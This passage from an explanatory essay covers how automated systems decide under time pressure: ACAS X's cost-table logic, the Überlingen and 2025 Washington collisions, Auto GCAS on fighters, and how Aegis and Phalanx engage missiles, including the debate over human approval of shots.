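Let k be the number of seconds to closest approach. The calculation begins at k = 0, where the answer is trivial. The cost is 1 if the aircraft are dangerously close (within 100 feet vertically, in the usual definition of a near midair collision) and 0 if they are not. For every earlier second, the computer uses the results it already has:

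J(k, s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(k − 1, s′) ]

J is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, c is the immediate cost of action a, and P is the probability that this action leads to state s′. The computer evaluates each action in each state at one second before closest approach, stores the results, and then repeats the process for two seconds, three seconds and so on. The finished table contains the expected cost of every action, and no one has written a rule for when to alert.

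An example with invented numbers shows how a threshold for issuing an advisory arises without anyone setting it. Another aircraft is climbing towards ours, and there is an even chance that it will level off within the next few seconds, which ends the danger. An advisory carries a penalty of 0.010 and a near collision a penalty of 1. An early advisory leaves a collision risk of 0.001, compared with 0.004 if it comes a few seconds later and 0.030 if it comes a few seconds after that.

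| | Expected cost of an advisory now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.010 + 0.001 = 0.011 | ½ × (0.010 + 0.004) = 0.007 |
| A few seconds later | 0.010 + 0.004 = 0.014 | ½ × (0.010 + 0.030) = 0.020 |

Waiting is better at first because the advisory often turns out to be unnecessary. A few seconds later, issuing the advisory is better. The computer has to work backwards because the calculation for waiting in the upper row uses the 0.014 from the lower row.

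A table covering every variable at once would be enormous. Three horizontal and three vertical variables, each divided into 20 values, give 64 million combinations, before counting the advisory in force. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, split the problem into two smaller ones so that the solution fits in memory. This works because advisories change only the vertical motion, so the computer can separately estimate the time left until closest approach from the horizontal motion. In the same example, the split leaves 8,000 horizontal combinations, plus 8,000 vertical ones for each second until closest approach.

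### Reading the table in flight

The calculation assumes that the state is known exactly, but in flight it never is. The tracking software estimates a set of possible states and the probability of each. For every action, the computer looks up the penalty in each possible state, interpolating between table entries where necessary, and averages the penalties, weighted by probability. It selects the action with the lowest average.

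Suppose the tracker gives a 70% probability that the other aircraft is level and a 30% probability that it is climbing towards ours. If it is level, the penalty is 0.002 for waiting and 0.011 for issuing an advisory. If it is climbing, the penalty is 0.060 for waiting and 0.015 for an advisory. Weighted by probability, the penalties are 0.019 for waiting and 0.012 for an advisory, so the computer issues an advisory even though the other aircraft is probably level. A system that considered only the most likely state would not have issued one.

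This shortcut assumes the uncertainty will vanish after the next step, so it assigns no value to actions that would gain information. This matters little here, because new measurements arrive each second whatever the computer does.

People still make the decisive judgements, but they make them during design. They must decide how many unnecessary advisories to accept to prevent one near collision, a judgement that can't be made by measurement. Designers assign a penalty to each, run simulations, look at when the system alerts and adjust the penalties. Holland and colleagues describe this tuning as a search for logic that is acceptable in operation as well as safe. If the model of pilot behaviour is wrong, the optimisation will produce advice suited to the modelled pilots rather than real ones.

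The NTSB cites FAA studies in which ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65% compared with TCAS II. The results come from simulations that replay real encounters with each system, not from airline service. The reduction in alerts may matter as much as the gain in safety, because pilots who hear fewer unnecessary advisories have less reason to distrust the next one.

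No airline was benefiting from either improvement at the start of 2026. The technical standard had been complete since 2018, but the NTSB reported that no operational ACAS Xa system had been deployed anywhere. Boeing and Airbus would not install equipment they could not certify in Europe, and European rules did not accept ACAS Xa until March 2025. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) now describes both ACAS Xa and TCAS II version 7.1 as meeting the European mandate. Airlines still do not have to switch, and manufacturers can keep producing existing TCAS models. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, so unless regulators force the change, it may come only when parts run out.

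### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger aircraft were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. The Boeing was flying from Bergamo to Brussels for DHL, and the Tupolev, of Bashkirian Airlines, was flying from Moscow to Barcelona. Both had TCAS II. They collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the events in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

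Controllers in Zurich were responsible for this airspace. One of the two on duty was resting, and the other was covering two workstations and two radio frequencies while guiding a delayed airliner towards Friedrichshafen. Maintenance work had put the radar computer into a reduced mode without the usual visual conflict alert and had taken the main telephone line out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment and tried to ring Zurich, but could not get through.

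The last 50 seconds went as follows:

| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev Tu-154 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | | Controller says to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS: descend | TCAS: climb |
| 29 | Descending | Controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS: increase descent | Descending |
| 13 | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Descending |
| 8 | Descending | TCAS: increase climb |
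| 0 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

The Tupolev's crew had just begun to descend when TCAS issued an instruction to climb. One of the pilots pointed out the contradiction, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction to descend, and the crew followed it. He also told them the other aircraft was at their two o'clock when it was at their ten o'clock, so they searched the wrong part of the sky.

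The controller did not know that TCAS had issued instructions to either crew. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after their advisory and 13 seconds before the collision, but he did not take it in. The problem seemed solved to him because he had seen two aircraft at the same altitude and told one to descend.

Either plan would probably have worked alone. If the Boeing had stayed level, the controller's instruction would have taken the Tupolev below it. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. They collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS, and both instructions were to descend.

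TCAS II could reverse its advice in flight, and a reversal telling the Boeing to climb might have saved both aircraft. But according to *TCAS II version 7.1*, version 7.0 of the software sometimes failed to reverse an advisory when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. This could happen when one aircraft followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. At Überlingen, the two aircraft descended almost together. The FAA's introduction to version 7.1 lists better reversals in such cases among the update's main changes.

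The BFU blamed the Swiss air traffic service, Skyguide, as well as the Tupolev's crew, because Skyguide had tolerated having one controller work alone at night. It also criticised international rules on how pilots should respond to advisories. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* summarised these rules as ambiguous enough for regulators and manufacturers to interpret differently. The Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid, so a crew that followed it could reasonably think the controller took priority over TCAS.

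Two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided in a similar way in January 2001, when one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend and the other followed a TCAS instruction to descend. Japan asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to clarify the rules, but ICAO had not done so by the time of the Überlingen collision.

### The advisory takes precedence

ICAO changed its procedures in 2003 to require a pilot who receives a resolution advisory to follow it, even if a controller says something else. The pilot must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A controller who learns of the advisory must stop giving that aircraft instructions that would change its path, and is no longer responsible for its separation until the conflict ends. PSA's manual contains the same rule for pilots, except when following the advisory would endanger the flight. Stall and ground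 proximity warnings take priority over TCAS.

A TCAS advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction because TCAS updates every second and has already coordinated with the other aircraft, while a controller may wait several seconds for a new radar position and usually cannot see which advisory a crew has received. The rule applies even though the controller often has a better idea of what both crews intend and usually has more options. The pilots have no time to find out which instruction is right, and a fixed rule lets each crew predict what the other will do.

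### What pilots do with the advice

The rule works only if pilots comply. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace and found that pilots often did not fly resolution advisories correctly, and that a number of aircraft operated there every day with TCAS out of service or set to give traffic advisories only. Pilots of these aircraft receive no resolution advisories, so they can't take part in a coordinated avoidance maneuver.

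In 2007, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of Lincoln Laboratory reported how pilots around Boston responded to TCAS advisories to climb. Only about 13% of the responses were as prompt and as strong as the system assumes. Most of the others were in the right direction but too slow or too gentle, and in about a quarter of all cases the pilots went the opposite way.

That is less alarming than it sounds, because not every advisory involves an imminent collision. A pilot who can see the other aircraft may reasonably believe the advisory is unnecessary, and is often right. But the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, or may not realise that the other crew is manoeuvring too. Responding weakly is less dangerous than manoeuvring in the direction opposite to the advisory. In the head-on example, the aircraft would still pass safely if both crews responded slowly, but one crew going the wrong way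 could cancel out the other's manoeuvre.

Some pilot errors came from the wording of the alerts. Version 7.0 used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly. *TCAS II version 7.1* reports many cases in which they increased their vertical speed instead. Version 7.1 says "Level off, level off", which is easier to follow correctly because there is only one way to level off.

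Airlines can check how well their pilots respond to TCAS advisories. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*, guidance that the airline association IATA wrote with EUROCONTROL, explains how to compare recorded flight data with the expected response. The comparison reveals late or weak manoeuvres even when nothing went wrong, and shows the airline what specifically to train.

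The other remedy is to automate the response. Airbus developed an autopilot function that flies the resolution advisory, first certified on the A380 in 2009. It starts the manoeuvre after a short, predictable delay. The pilot supervises and can disconnect the autopilot to take over, a role known as being "on the loop". A wrong advisory therefore takes effect before anyone has judged it, although under the precedence rule the pilot should have followed it anyway. If the autopilot is off, the display guides the pilot through the manoeuvre.

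### Washington, 29 January 2025

TCAS II cannot help much when aircraft meet close to the ground. On the evening of 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when it collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac. Nearly two minutes before the collision, the controller told its crew about the jet. The instructor pilot said he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes the pilot responsible for seeing and avoiding the other aircraft. The controller approved the request. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away in the dark, one of five aircraft approaching from the south, and the NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified it.

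The controller's computer raised a conflict alert 26 seconds before impact. He was finishing an exchange with another helicopter, and about 6 seconds later he asked the Black Hawk's crew whether they had the jet in sight. He then told them to pass behind it, but one of the Black Hawk's pilots pressed a transmit button for 0.8 seconds during the instruction, which blocked most of it. The instructor again said he had the aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved. Neither crew received a safety alert, the urgent warning that controllers give when aircraft are dangerously close.

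The controller's six seconds were close to the time TCAS allows a trained pilot to begin responding to an unambiguous instruction, but his alert was much less clear. It looked and sounded the same whether two aircraft were about to collide or were already moving apart, and it was audible during 18 of his radio transmissions in the 30 minutes before the accident. The NTSB cites a 2007 study of 607 conflict alerts by Allendoerfer and colleagues, which was the basis for an estimate that 81 to 87% were nuisance alerts. When controllers in that study acted, they had done so before the alert 67% of the time. Controllers therefore learn little new from most alerts and have little reason to expect the next one to be different.

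On the jet, TCAS II worked as designed. It announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were roughly 1 nautical mile apart and closing at about 200 knots. That makes tau 18 seconds, close to the 20-second threshold for low altitude. It gave no resolution advisory because the jet was only 448 feet above the ground, and TCAS II does not issue them below 900 feet in a descent or 1,100 feet in a climb. The pilots had instructions not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and they were making a demanding turn to land. They saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

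Limiting advisories near the ground makes sense because a "descend" instruction at 400 feet could cause an accident, and advisories during landing distract pilots and may make them abandon approaches unnecessarily. The particular limits, though, reflect old technology. According to the NTSB, aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so many of these alarms can be filtered out, but nobody lowered the limits. Only one of the five PSA pilots investigators asked knew the altitude at which TCAS stops giving resolution advisories.

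The NTSB simulated the accident with newer equipment:

| Equipment simulated | Result |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with current limits | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, still no resolution advisory |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with advisories down to 300 ft | Risk of a near collision more than 90% lower |
| ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, on the Black Hawk | Risk more than 50% lower, with the jet's TCAS II unchanged |

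The better algorithm alone would have given the jet's crew more time to look for the helicopter, but no instruction to avoid it. The large improvement came from changing the altitude limit. These figures apply only to the geometry of one accident and exclude the unnecessary advisories that a 300-foot limit might cause at other airports, as well as the conflicts that could follow when aircraft break off their landings.

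The NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to evaluate whether it could safely lower the limits in ACAS Xa and, if so, to require the change on existing aircraft. It also called for ACAS X on new and existing airliners, and for ACAS Xr on all helicopters in the busiest airspace once the standard is ready. It recommended that traffic advisories include the other aircraft's location, so that pilots don't have to look down at a screen before they look outside. It also asked for controllers' conflict alerts to reflect how severe each conflict is.

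Better equipment would not have fixed the main problem. The NTSB's probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, its failure to review the route and the system's heavy reliance on visual separation. Even a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, over the eastern shoreline, would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach path. In the agency's data, aeroplanes and helicopters on these routes came within 500 feet of each other 348 times between January 2018 and February 2025. TCAS is meant to catch rare failures of separation, but the route produced close encounters several times a month, at altitudes where TCAS gives no instructions.

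### Auto GCAS: taking control at the last moment

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force began using it on the F-16 in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. Lockheed Martin developed it with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA.

The computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety margin, and starts the manoeuvre only when the path is about to touch the margin.

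Auto GCAS intervenes about a second and a half before it would be too late to avoid the ground, which leaves no time to ask the pilot for approval. A fighter diving at 60 degrees and 500 knots loses about 730 feet every second. If the system allowed a pilot the 5 seconds that TCAS assumes, it would have to warn more than 3,600 feet higher. Fighter pilots deliberately fly low and dive steeply, so they would get warnings during ordinary training and might switch the system off. Because Auto GCAS waits, it acts mainly in situations no pilot would choose. Its designers ranked doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way above avoiding the ground.

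The pilot may also be unable to respond. In 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft entered a steep dive. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for him to recover. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive as the student was regaining consciousness. Lockheed Martin has credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Counting a save means judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time, and there is little doubt about that when the pilot was unconscious.

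Auto GCAS has an easier problem than TCAS in some respects. Terrain is stationary and mapped before the flight, while another aircraft can manoeuvre and its crew may ignore an instruction. An airliner also can't roll and pull up like a fighter without injuring passengers, so its collision avoidance system has to act much earlier, when the danger is less certain. The extra time allows the pilot to fly the manoeuvre, but acting earlier also produces unnecessary advisories, which lead some pilots to disregard the system. Auto GCAS avoids most false alarms by acting so late that only an automated system can respond in time. Pilots can override a mistaken activation if they are conscious.

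## How does a warship decide to fire in seconds?

Auto GCAS can act without the pilot's approval because flying into the ground is always a mistake. A warship's computers must first identify an object, which could be a missile, an airliner or a friendly jet with a broken transponder. Aegis divides this work between computers and a watch team of ten or twelve people. Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, and describes the division in detail in *Army of None* (2018).

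### One missile through Aegis

Military writers call the steps from first detection to the result of the shot a kill chain. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, by Johnson, Green and colleagues, defines it as the series of processes and decisions involved in using weapons. Public documents support the following outline for Aegis, but the settings a ship uses at sea are secret.

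| Step | What the computer does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Steers the radar beams and picks out echoes | Chooses which sectors to search most closely |
| Track formation | Joins detections and merges sensor data | Watches for false tracks |
| Identification | Compares the track with set conditions | Checks other evidence and may radio a warning |
| Threat ranking | Estimates what can hit the ship, and when | Can change the priorities |
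| Choice of weapon | Matches weapons to targets | Chooses, or accepts the match |
| Firing | Calculates the interception and guides the missile | Orders the shot, except in the fully automatic mode |
| Assessment | Checks whether the target is still flying | Orders another shot or stops firing |

The radar, called AN/SPY, has fixed panels and steers its beams electronically. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), it can search, track more than 100 targets and guide missiles at the same time. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander, explains that before a deployment, operators collect the characteristics of likely threats in the region and set where the radar should concentrate. Coastlines and turbulent air can still produce false contacts or hide real ones. The Navy keeps the frequency of these errors classified.

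A single echo gives an object's position but not its speed or direction. If each position can be wrong by 50 metres, the speed calculated from two positions can be wrong by up to 100 metres per second when they are taken one second apart, but by at most 20 when they are taken five seconds apart. The ship therefore needs some of the available time to work out how the object is moving. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) describes how a computer called Command and Decision merges measurements from several sensors into one track.

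Command and Decision then has five kinds of evidence for identifying the object, according to Montgomery: its position, its motion, any identity already assigned to it, its reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. Neither a missile nor an aircraft with a failed transponder sends an IFF reply. If there is time, the crew can add evidence the radar lacks, such as an airline timetable or a pilot's answer on the radio. Mistakes in identification have killed airline passengers and allied aircrew.

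Aegis's formula for ranking threats is not public, but distance alone would be a poor guide because a faster missile can arrive sooner from farther away. A Mach 2.5 missile 20 km away arrives in about 24 seconds, while a Mach 0.9 missile 12 km away takes about 39.

In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*, Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, said the software pairs weapons with targets by weighing, for example, whether to fire a long-range missile early or wait. An early shot leaves time for another, but it uses a missile that a destroyer normally has to return to port to replace.

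Guidance can limit how many targets a ship can engage at once, even when decisions are instant. Some interceptors need a radar on the ship, called an illuminator, to light up the target in the last seconds of flight. The War Zone reports that Ticonderoga-class cruisers have four illuminators and Arleigh Burke-class destroyers have three, so a destroyer can guide only a few of these interceptors through their final seconds at once. Newer missiles such as the SM-6 carry their own radar, which eases this limit.

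A ship has time for a second shot only if it fires the first soon enough. In the earlier example, the ship detects a missile at 28 km and its interceptor averages Mach 2. If the ship launches 10 seconds after detection, the interceptor meets a Mach 0.9 missile about 17 km away. If it misses and the ship takes another 10 seconds to notice and launch again, the second interceptor meets the missile almost 10 km out, still beyond the 5 km minimum. A Mach 2.5 missile is already within 9 km at the first interception, and 10 seconds later it is about to hit the ship.

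Against the faster missile, the ship would have to launch two interceptors together or leave the second attempt to a close-in weapon system. If each interceptor independently has a 70% chance of stopping a missile, two give a 91% chance, whether the ship launches them together or waits to see if the first misses before launching the second. But waiting uses an average of 1.3 interceptors instead of two.

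### Doctrine statements

The crew writes the conditions that govern Aegis's automatic responses as if-then rules, called doctrine statements. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat system manuals, requires the manuals to cover how such rules adjust and select automated reactions to threats. Real statements are secret, but an invented one shows how they work:

*If an air track is within 15 nautical miles, below 500 feet, faster than 400 knots, on course to pass within 1 nautical mile of the ship, and sending no friendly IFF reply, then engage it automatically.*

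The calculation that a conflict alert uses for two aircraft also gives the distance at which the track will pass the ship. The table applies the statement to four tracks, all within 15 nautical miles of the ship and heading for it.

| | Cruise missile | Airliner | Attack drone | Friendly jet, broken transponder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 16 ft | 30,000 ft | 300 ft | 400 ft |
| Speed | 595 knots | 450 knots | 100 knots | 420 knots |
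| Friendly IFF reply | No | No | No | No |
| Result | Fire | Hold | Hold | Fire |

Under this rule, the ship doesn't fire at the airliner, because of its height. But it also doesn't fire at the drone, which is too slow, and it does fire at the friendly jet. Lowering the minimum speed to 80 knots would catch the drone, but also any helicopter that fails to reply. The crew could protect returning jets by excluding the direction they come from, but an attacker who discovered the gap could use it too. If two kinds of object give the same measurements, no limits can separate them, and the captain has to decide whether it is worse to fire at a harmless object or to miss a threat.

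The effects of overlapping statements are harder to foresee. A second statement might require a person to approve every shot at an aircraft, and a low, fast jet would then meet the conditions of both. The crew needs to know in advance which rule prevails. Ten yes-or-no conditions allow 1,024 combinations, too many to think through one by one. Schmid, Zitzman and colleagues write in *Next Generation Combat Systems* (2005) that predicting what an automated combat system will do if left alone is "not a trivial exercise". Montgomery also found that operators distrusted Aegis partly because they did not fully understand how its doctrine statements interact.

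Crews deal with this by preparing early and testing at sea. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre when Scharre visited, said that a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors starts writing the statements months before a deployment. The board considers the mission and intelligence about the region, then sends its recommendations to the captain for approval. When the ship arrives, the crew disables the weapons and switches the statements on to see whether ordinary traffic would trigger a launch. This test can reveal a statement that would cause the ship to fire at local airliners, but it cannot reproduce wartime traffic.

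### From manual to Auto-Special

Doctrine statements also specify how much the computer may do by itself. Scharre describes four settings:

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do | Person's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Supplies tracks and calculations | Direct the engagement and fire | In the loop |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decide and fire | In the loop |
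| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action before firing | In the loop |
| Auto-Special | Targets and fires at tracks that meet the conditions | Nothing, but can intervene | On the loop |

One ship can use several settings at once. A captain might allow Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which arrive with little warning, and keep Auto SM for aircraft. Galluch's crews grouped their statements into packages, and could activate the one for a mass attack with a single button. He described Auto-Special as an option for "kill or be killed" situations. He said he had sailed in the Gulf for months with no doctrine active but with the statements tested and ready.

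Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, or delegate that power in written orders to the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's defence during a watch. Galluch had 18 years of experience when he took command of an Aegis destroyer. A senior officer who knows the ship therefore makes the decision, but may do so days before the ship fires at anything under that doctrine.

As a further control, no electrical signal can launch a missile until someone inserts and turns the key of the Fire Inhibit Switch. In a simulation Scharre watched, Auto-Special was active, but nothing fired until the tactical action officer turned the key. The missile launched moments later, and the officer immediately turned the key back. In a second demonstration, the crew let the computer fire a simulated missile and then destroyed it in flight.

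Auto-Special is less automatic than its description suggests, because with the key off the computer must wait for a person, as it would in the other settings. But turning the key does not approve a particular target. If two tracks meet the conditions at that moment, the officer may have had only one of them in mind.

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021), a former US deputy defence secretary, emphasises that Aegis can also return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. A captain can use the automatic setting for a single wave of missiles and switch it off before the ship's own aircraft return.

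Montgomery thinks the Navy's caution could lead to the loss of a ship. Her paper opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer USS Nitze, which is on a peacetime mission in the South China Sea with the key off and Aegis set to wait for permission. When the alarm sounds, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away, and the interceptors launch too late. Calabrese also told The War Zone that there is "really no time for the operator to be in the loop", and expected crews to rely on a veto over the system's choices. He works for the company that sells the automation, but the short flight times of fast missiles support his view.

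The opposing risk is an accidental launch in peacetime, which could destroy an airliner or start a war. Which danger is greater depends largely on how much warning a ship would get. If rising tension or an attack elsewhere gives even a minute's notice, the captain can then activate doctrine the crew has already tested, and keep approval of each shot at other times. If the first warning is a Mach 2.5 missile crossing the horizon, the crew has to switch over within the same 19 seconds it has for everything else. Montgomery's story shows that such a surprise is possible, but not how likely it is.

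### Several missiles at once

The earlier examples gave a time budget of 67 seconds for a Mach 0.9 missile and 19 for one at Mach 2.5. Suppose several missiles cross the horizon together. The radar tracks them all at the same time, which takes 5 seconds, but the ship prepares its launches one after another. The remaining time, divided equally, is:

| Missiles arriving together | Time for each at Mach 0.9 | Time for each at Mach 2.5 |
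|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 s | 14 s |
| 2 | 31 s | 7 s |
| 4 | 15.5 s | 3.5 s |
| 8 | 7.8 s | 1.8 s |

In Scharre's simulations, a practised team took well under a minute to fire manually, and Semi-Auto cut this time by more than half. If each launch took 40 seconds in manual, 15 in Semi-Auto and 5 in Auto-Special, the team could engage one of the slower missiles in manual before time ran out, four in Semi-Auto and twelve in Auto-Special. Against the faster missiles, Auto-Special would allow two launches and the other modes none.

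The example is harder than many real attacks, because missiles rarely arrive at exactly the same moment and several operators can work in parallel. In other ways it is easier than a real attack might be, because the crew may want to fire two interceptors at each missile, and all of the ship's illuminators may be busy. A team that needs 40 seconds per launch can keep up indefinitely if the missiles come at least 40 seconds apart, but it falls further behind with each missile if they come closer together.

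Galluch similarly told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two threats, but that a small watch team can miss missiles coming from several directions while it is also directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting patrol boats. His one-button package replaces decisions about individual tracks with a single decision about which kinds of track to shoot at. That decision takes the same time for eight missiles as for one, but if the conditions it sets are wrong, the ship can make the same mistake eight times.

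### How the Phalanx gun aims

Missiles that get past the interceptors leave too little time for the full Aegis sequence. The Phalanx carries its own search radar, tracking radar and computer next to the gun, and runs through a short loop:

1. The search radar finds an object nearby.
2. The computer tests whether the object is approaching, whether its speed is within set limits, and whether it could still turn and hit the ship.
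3. The tracking radar follows the object, and the computer calculates where to aim.
4. The gun fires when the target comes within range, unless the crew has set it to wait for permission.
5. The radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds. The computer measures how far apart they pass and corrects the aim.
6. The gun stops when the target no longer meets the test, and the search continues.

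The second step tests only motion. Phalanx does not query IFF (identification friend or foe), so a friendly aircraft that flies fast and straight at the ship can look much like a missile. The crew has to keep such aircraft clear or hold the gun's fire. The motion test is much cruder than the judgements a doctrine statement can express, but it takes less information and time.

The gun is accurate enough to be useful because it tracks its own rounds, which engineers call closed-loop spotting. At a range of 1.6 km, rounds averaging 900 metres per second take about 1.8 seconds to arrive, and gravity pulls them down about 16 metres on the way. The computer can allow for gravity, but wind, vibration and small alignment errors remain. At that range, an aiming error of a tenth of a degree puts the rounds 2.8 metres off target, and a cruise missile seen from the front is usually well under a metre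 wide.

The correction can't begin until the first rounds reach the target. At 1.6 km, a three-second burst therefore includes little more than one second of corrected fire. At 500 metres, the rounds arrive in about half a second and corrections come much faster, but by then the missile has almost reached the ship. No person could make these corrections, so people decide only whether to let the gun start and whether to stop it.

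### USS Gravely, 30 January 2024

On 30 January 2024 the US destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx close-in gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile over the Red Sea. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* (2024) cited four US officials who said the missile had come within a mile of the ship. Destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, and this was the first time in the campaign that a destroyer had needed to use its Phalanx.

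The missile was probably about five seconds from impact, though estimates differ. In Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, retired US Navy captain Carl Schuster put its speed at about 600 miles an hour and the time left at about 4 seconds, though a full mile at that speed takes 6. Tollast's *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (2024) gives the speed of Houthi cruise missiles as about 1,100 km an hour, at which a mile takes just over 5 seconds. In Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), an official used the longer nautical mile, which takes almost 7 seconds at Schuster's speed.

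Schuster thought the gun had fired for 2 to 3 seconds, which is 150 to 225 rounds at 4,500 rounds a minute. Adding the length of the burst to the flight time of the rounds suggests that the gun opened fire roughly 10 seconds before the missile would have hit. This is an estimate based on another estimate, but it gives an idea of how late a decision could safely be made.

Officials did not say whether the Phalanx fired by itself or waited for a sailor. News reports called it an automated gun, and *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Phalanx and Aegis among the systems that can select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions. Both describe what the Phalanx can do, not how the crew had set it. The timing does not settle the question either, because if Gravely's radar had picked up the missile 28 km away,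 the crew would have had about 90 seconds to get ready, and a sailor with a finger on the button could have fired in time.

It is also not publicly known why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, told Navy Times that the missile may have flown too low for the ship to see it early, or that the ship may have tried its five-inch gun and missed. The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024) adds that US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not specify whether the missile had been aimed at Gravely. The intended target would make no difference to Phalanx, which tests only whether an object could hit the ship.

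Debris from a missile destroyed at this range can still hit the ship. Schuster said that large pieces can fly up to 500 metres. He estimated that about 2% of the debris from a slow cruise missile like this one might reach the ship, compared with as much as 70% from a supersonic or ballistic missile. He also doubted that Phalanx could engage a ballistic missile falling from above. The gun gives a ship one more chance to stop slower missiles, but it may only reduce the damage from the fastest ones.

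### What the Red Sea tested

Most early Houthi attacks did not strain the crews' ability to handle several targets at once. Navy Times reported that destroyers had mostly shot down one or two at a time. Van Tol said the missiles and drones were not "very high-performance weapons" and that it remained to be seen how crews would cope with larger coordinated attacks.

Some attacks were bigger. US Central Command reported that on 9 January 2024 American and British forces shot down 18 drones, two cruise missiles and a ballistic missile. But the defence involved four warships and fighters from an aircraft carrier, and most of the targets were slow. A drone flying at 100 knots takes about nine minutes to cover 28 km, long enough for a crew to examine it, choose a weapon and try again after a miss.

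In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the commander of US naval surface forces, said that in 15 months of fighting, ships had fired 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6 missiles, 20 missiles of two other types and 160 five-inch shells at Houthi missiles and drones. That averages less than one shot a day, though ships fired more on the worst nights. The figures are good evidence that Aegis crews can defend ships over a long campaign. They are little help in judging Auto-Special, because the Navy has not published how often, if ever, a ship used it in this campaign.

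Other navies divide the work in similar ways. The British destroyer HMS Diamond, which took part on 9 January, carries Sea Viper, which combines a rotating radar with Aster missiles. The missiles use their own radar for the last part of the flight, so Sea Viper doesn't depend on a small number of illuminators. The Dutch-built Goalkeeper is a close-in gun like Phalanx but fires heavier 30 mm rounds. It can run automatically from detection to firing, then move to the next target. Goalkeeper is commonly reported to take 5.5 seconds from detecting a Mach 2 missile to destroying it. If a crew had to approve the shot within that time, the gun would have little time left to fire.

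### Where machine learning comes in

The automation described so far does not need machine learning. Engineers and crews wrote its rules, and Aegis was firing by doctrine decades before current AI. Machine learning is used mainly at the start of the kill chain. Watermolen reports that it now speeds up radar processing by filtering out environmental noise, which helps particularly with small drones that are hard to tell from clutter.

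Staff ashore use machine learning differently, to search for targets in more images than analysts can examine, and they usually have minutes or hours to check what the software finds. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then US Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. People checked the results before anyone attacked. Moore also said that Central Command had tried software that recommended weapons and the order of attack, and that it frequently did worse than people.

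Software's success at finding objects is no evidence that it can choose weapons well. An image detector can learn from many labelled pictures of ships, but software that chooses which missile to shoot first has few real attacks to learn from. Even after an attack, nobody can be sure whether another choice would have worked better.

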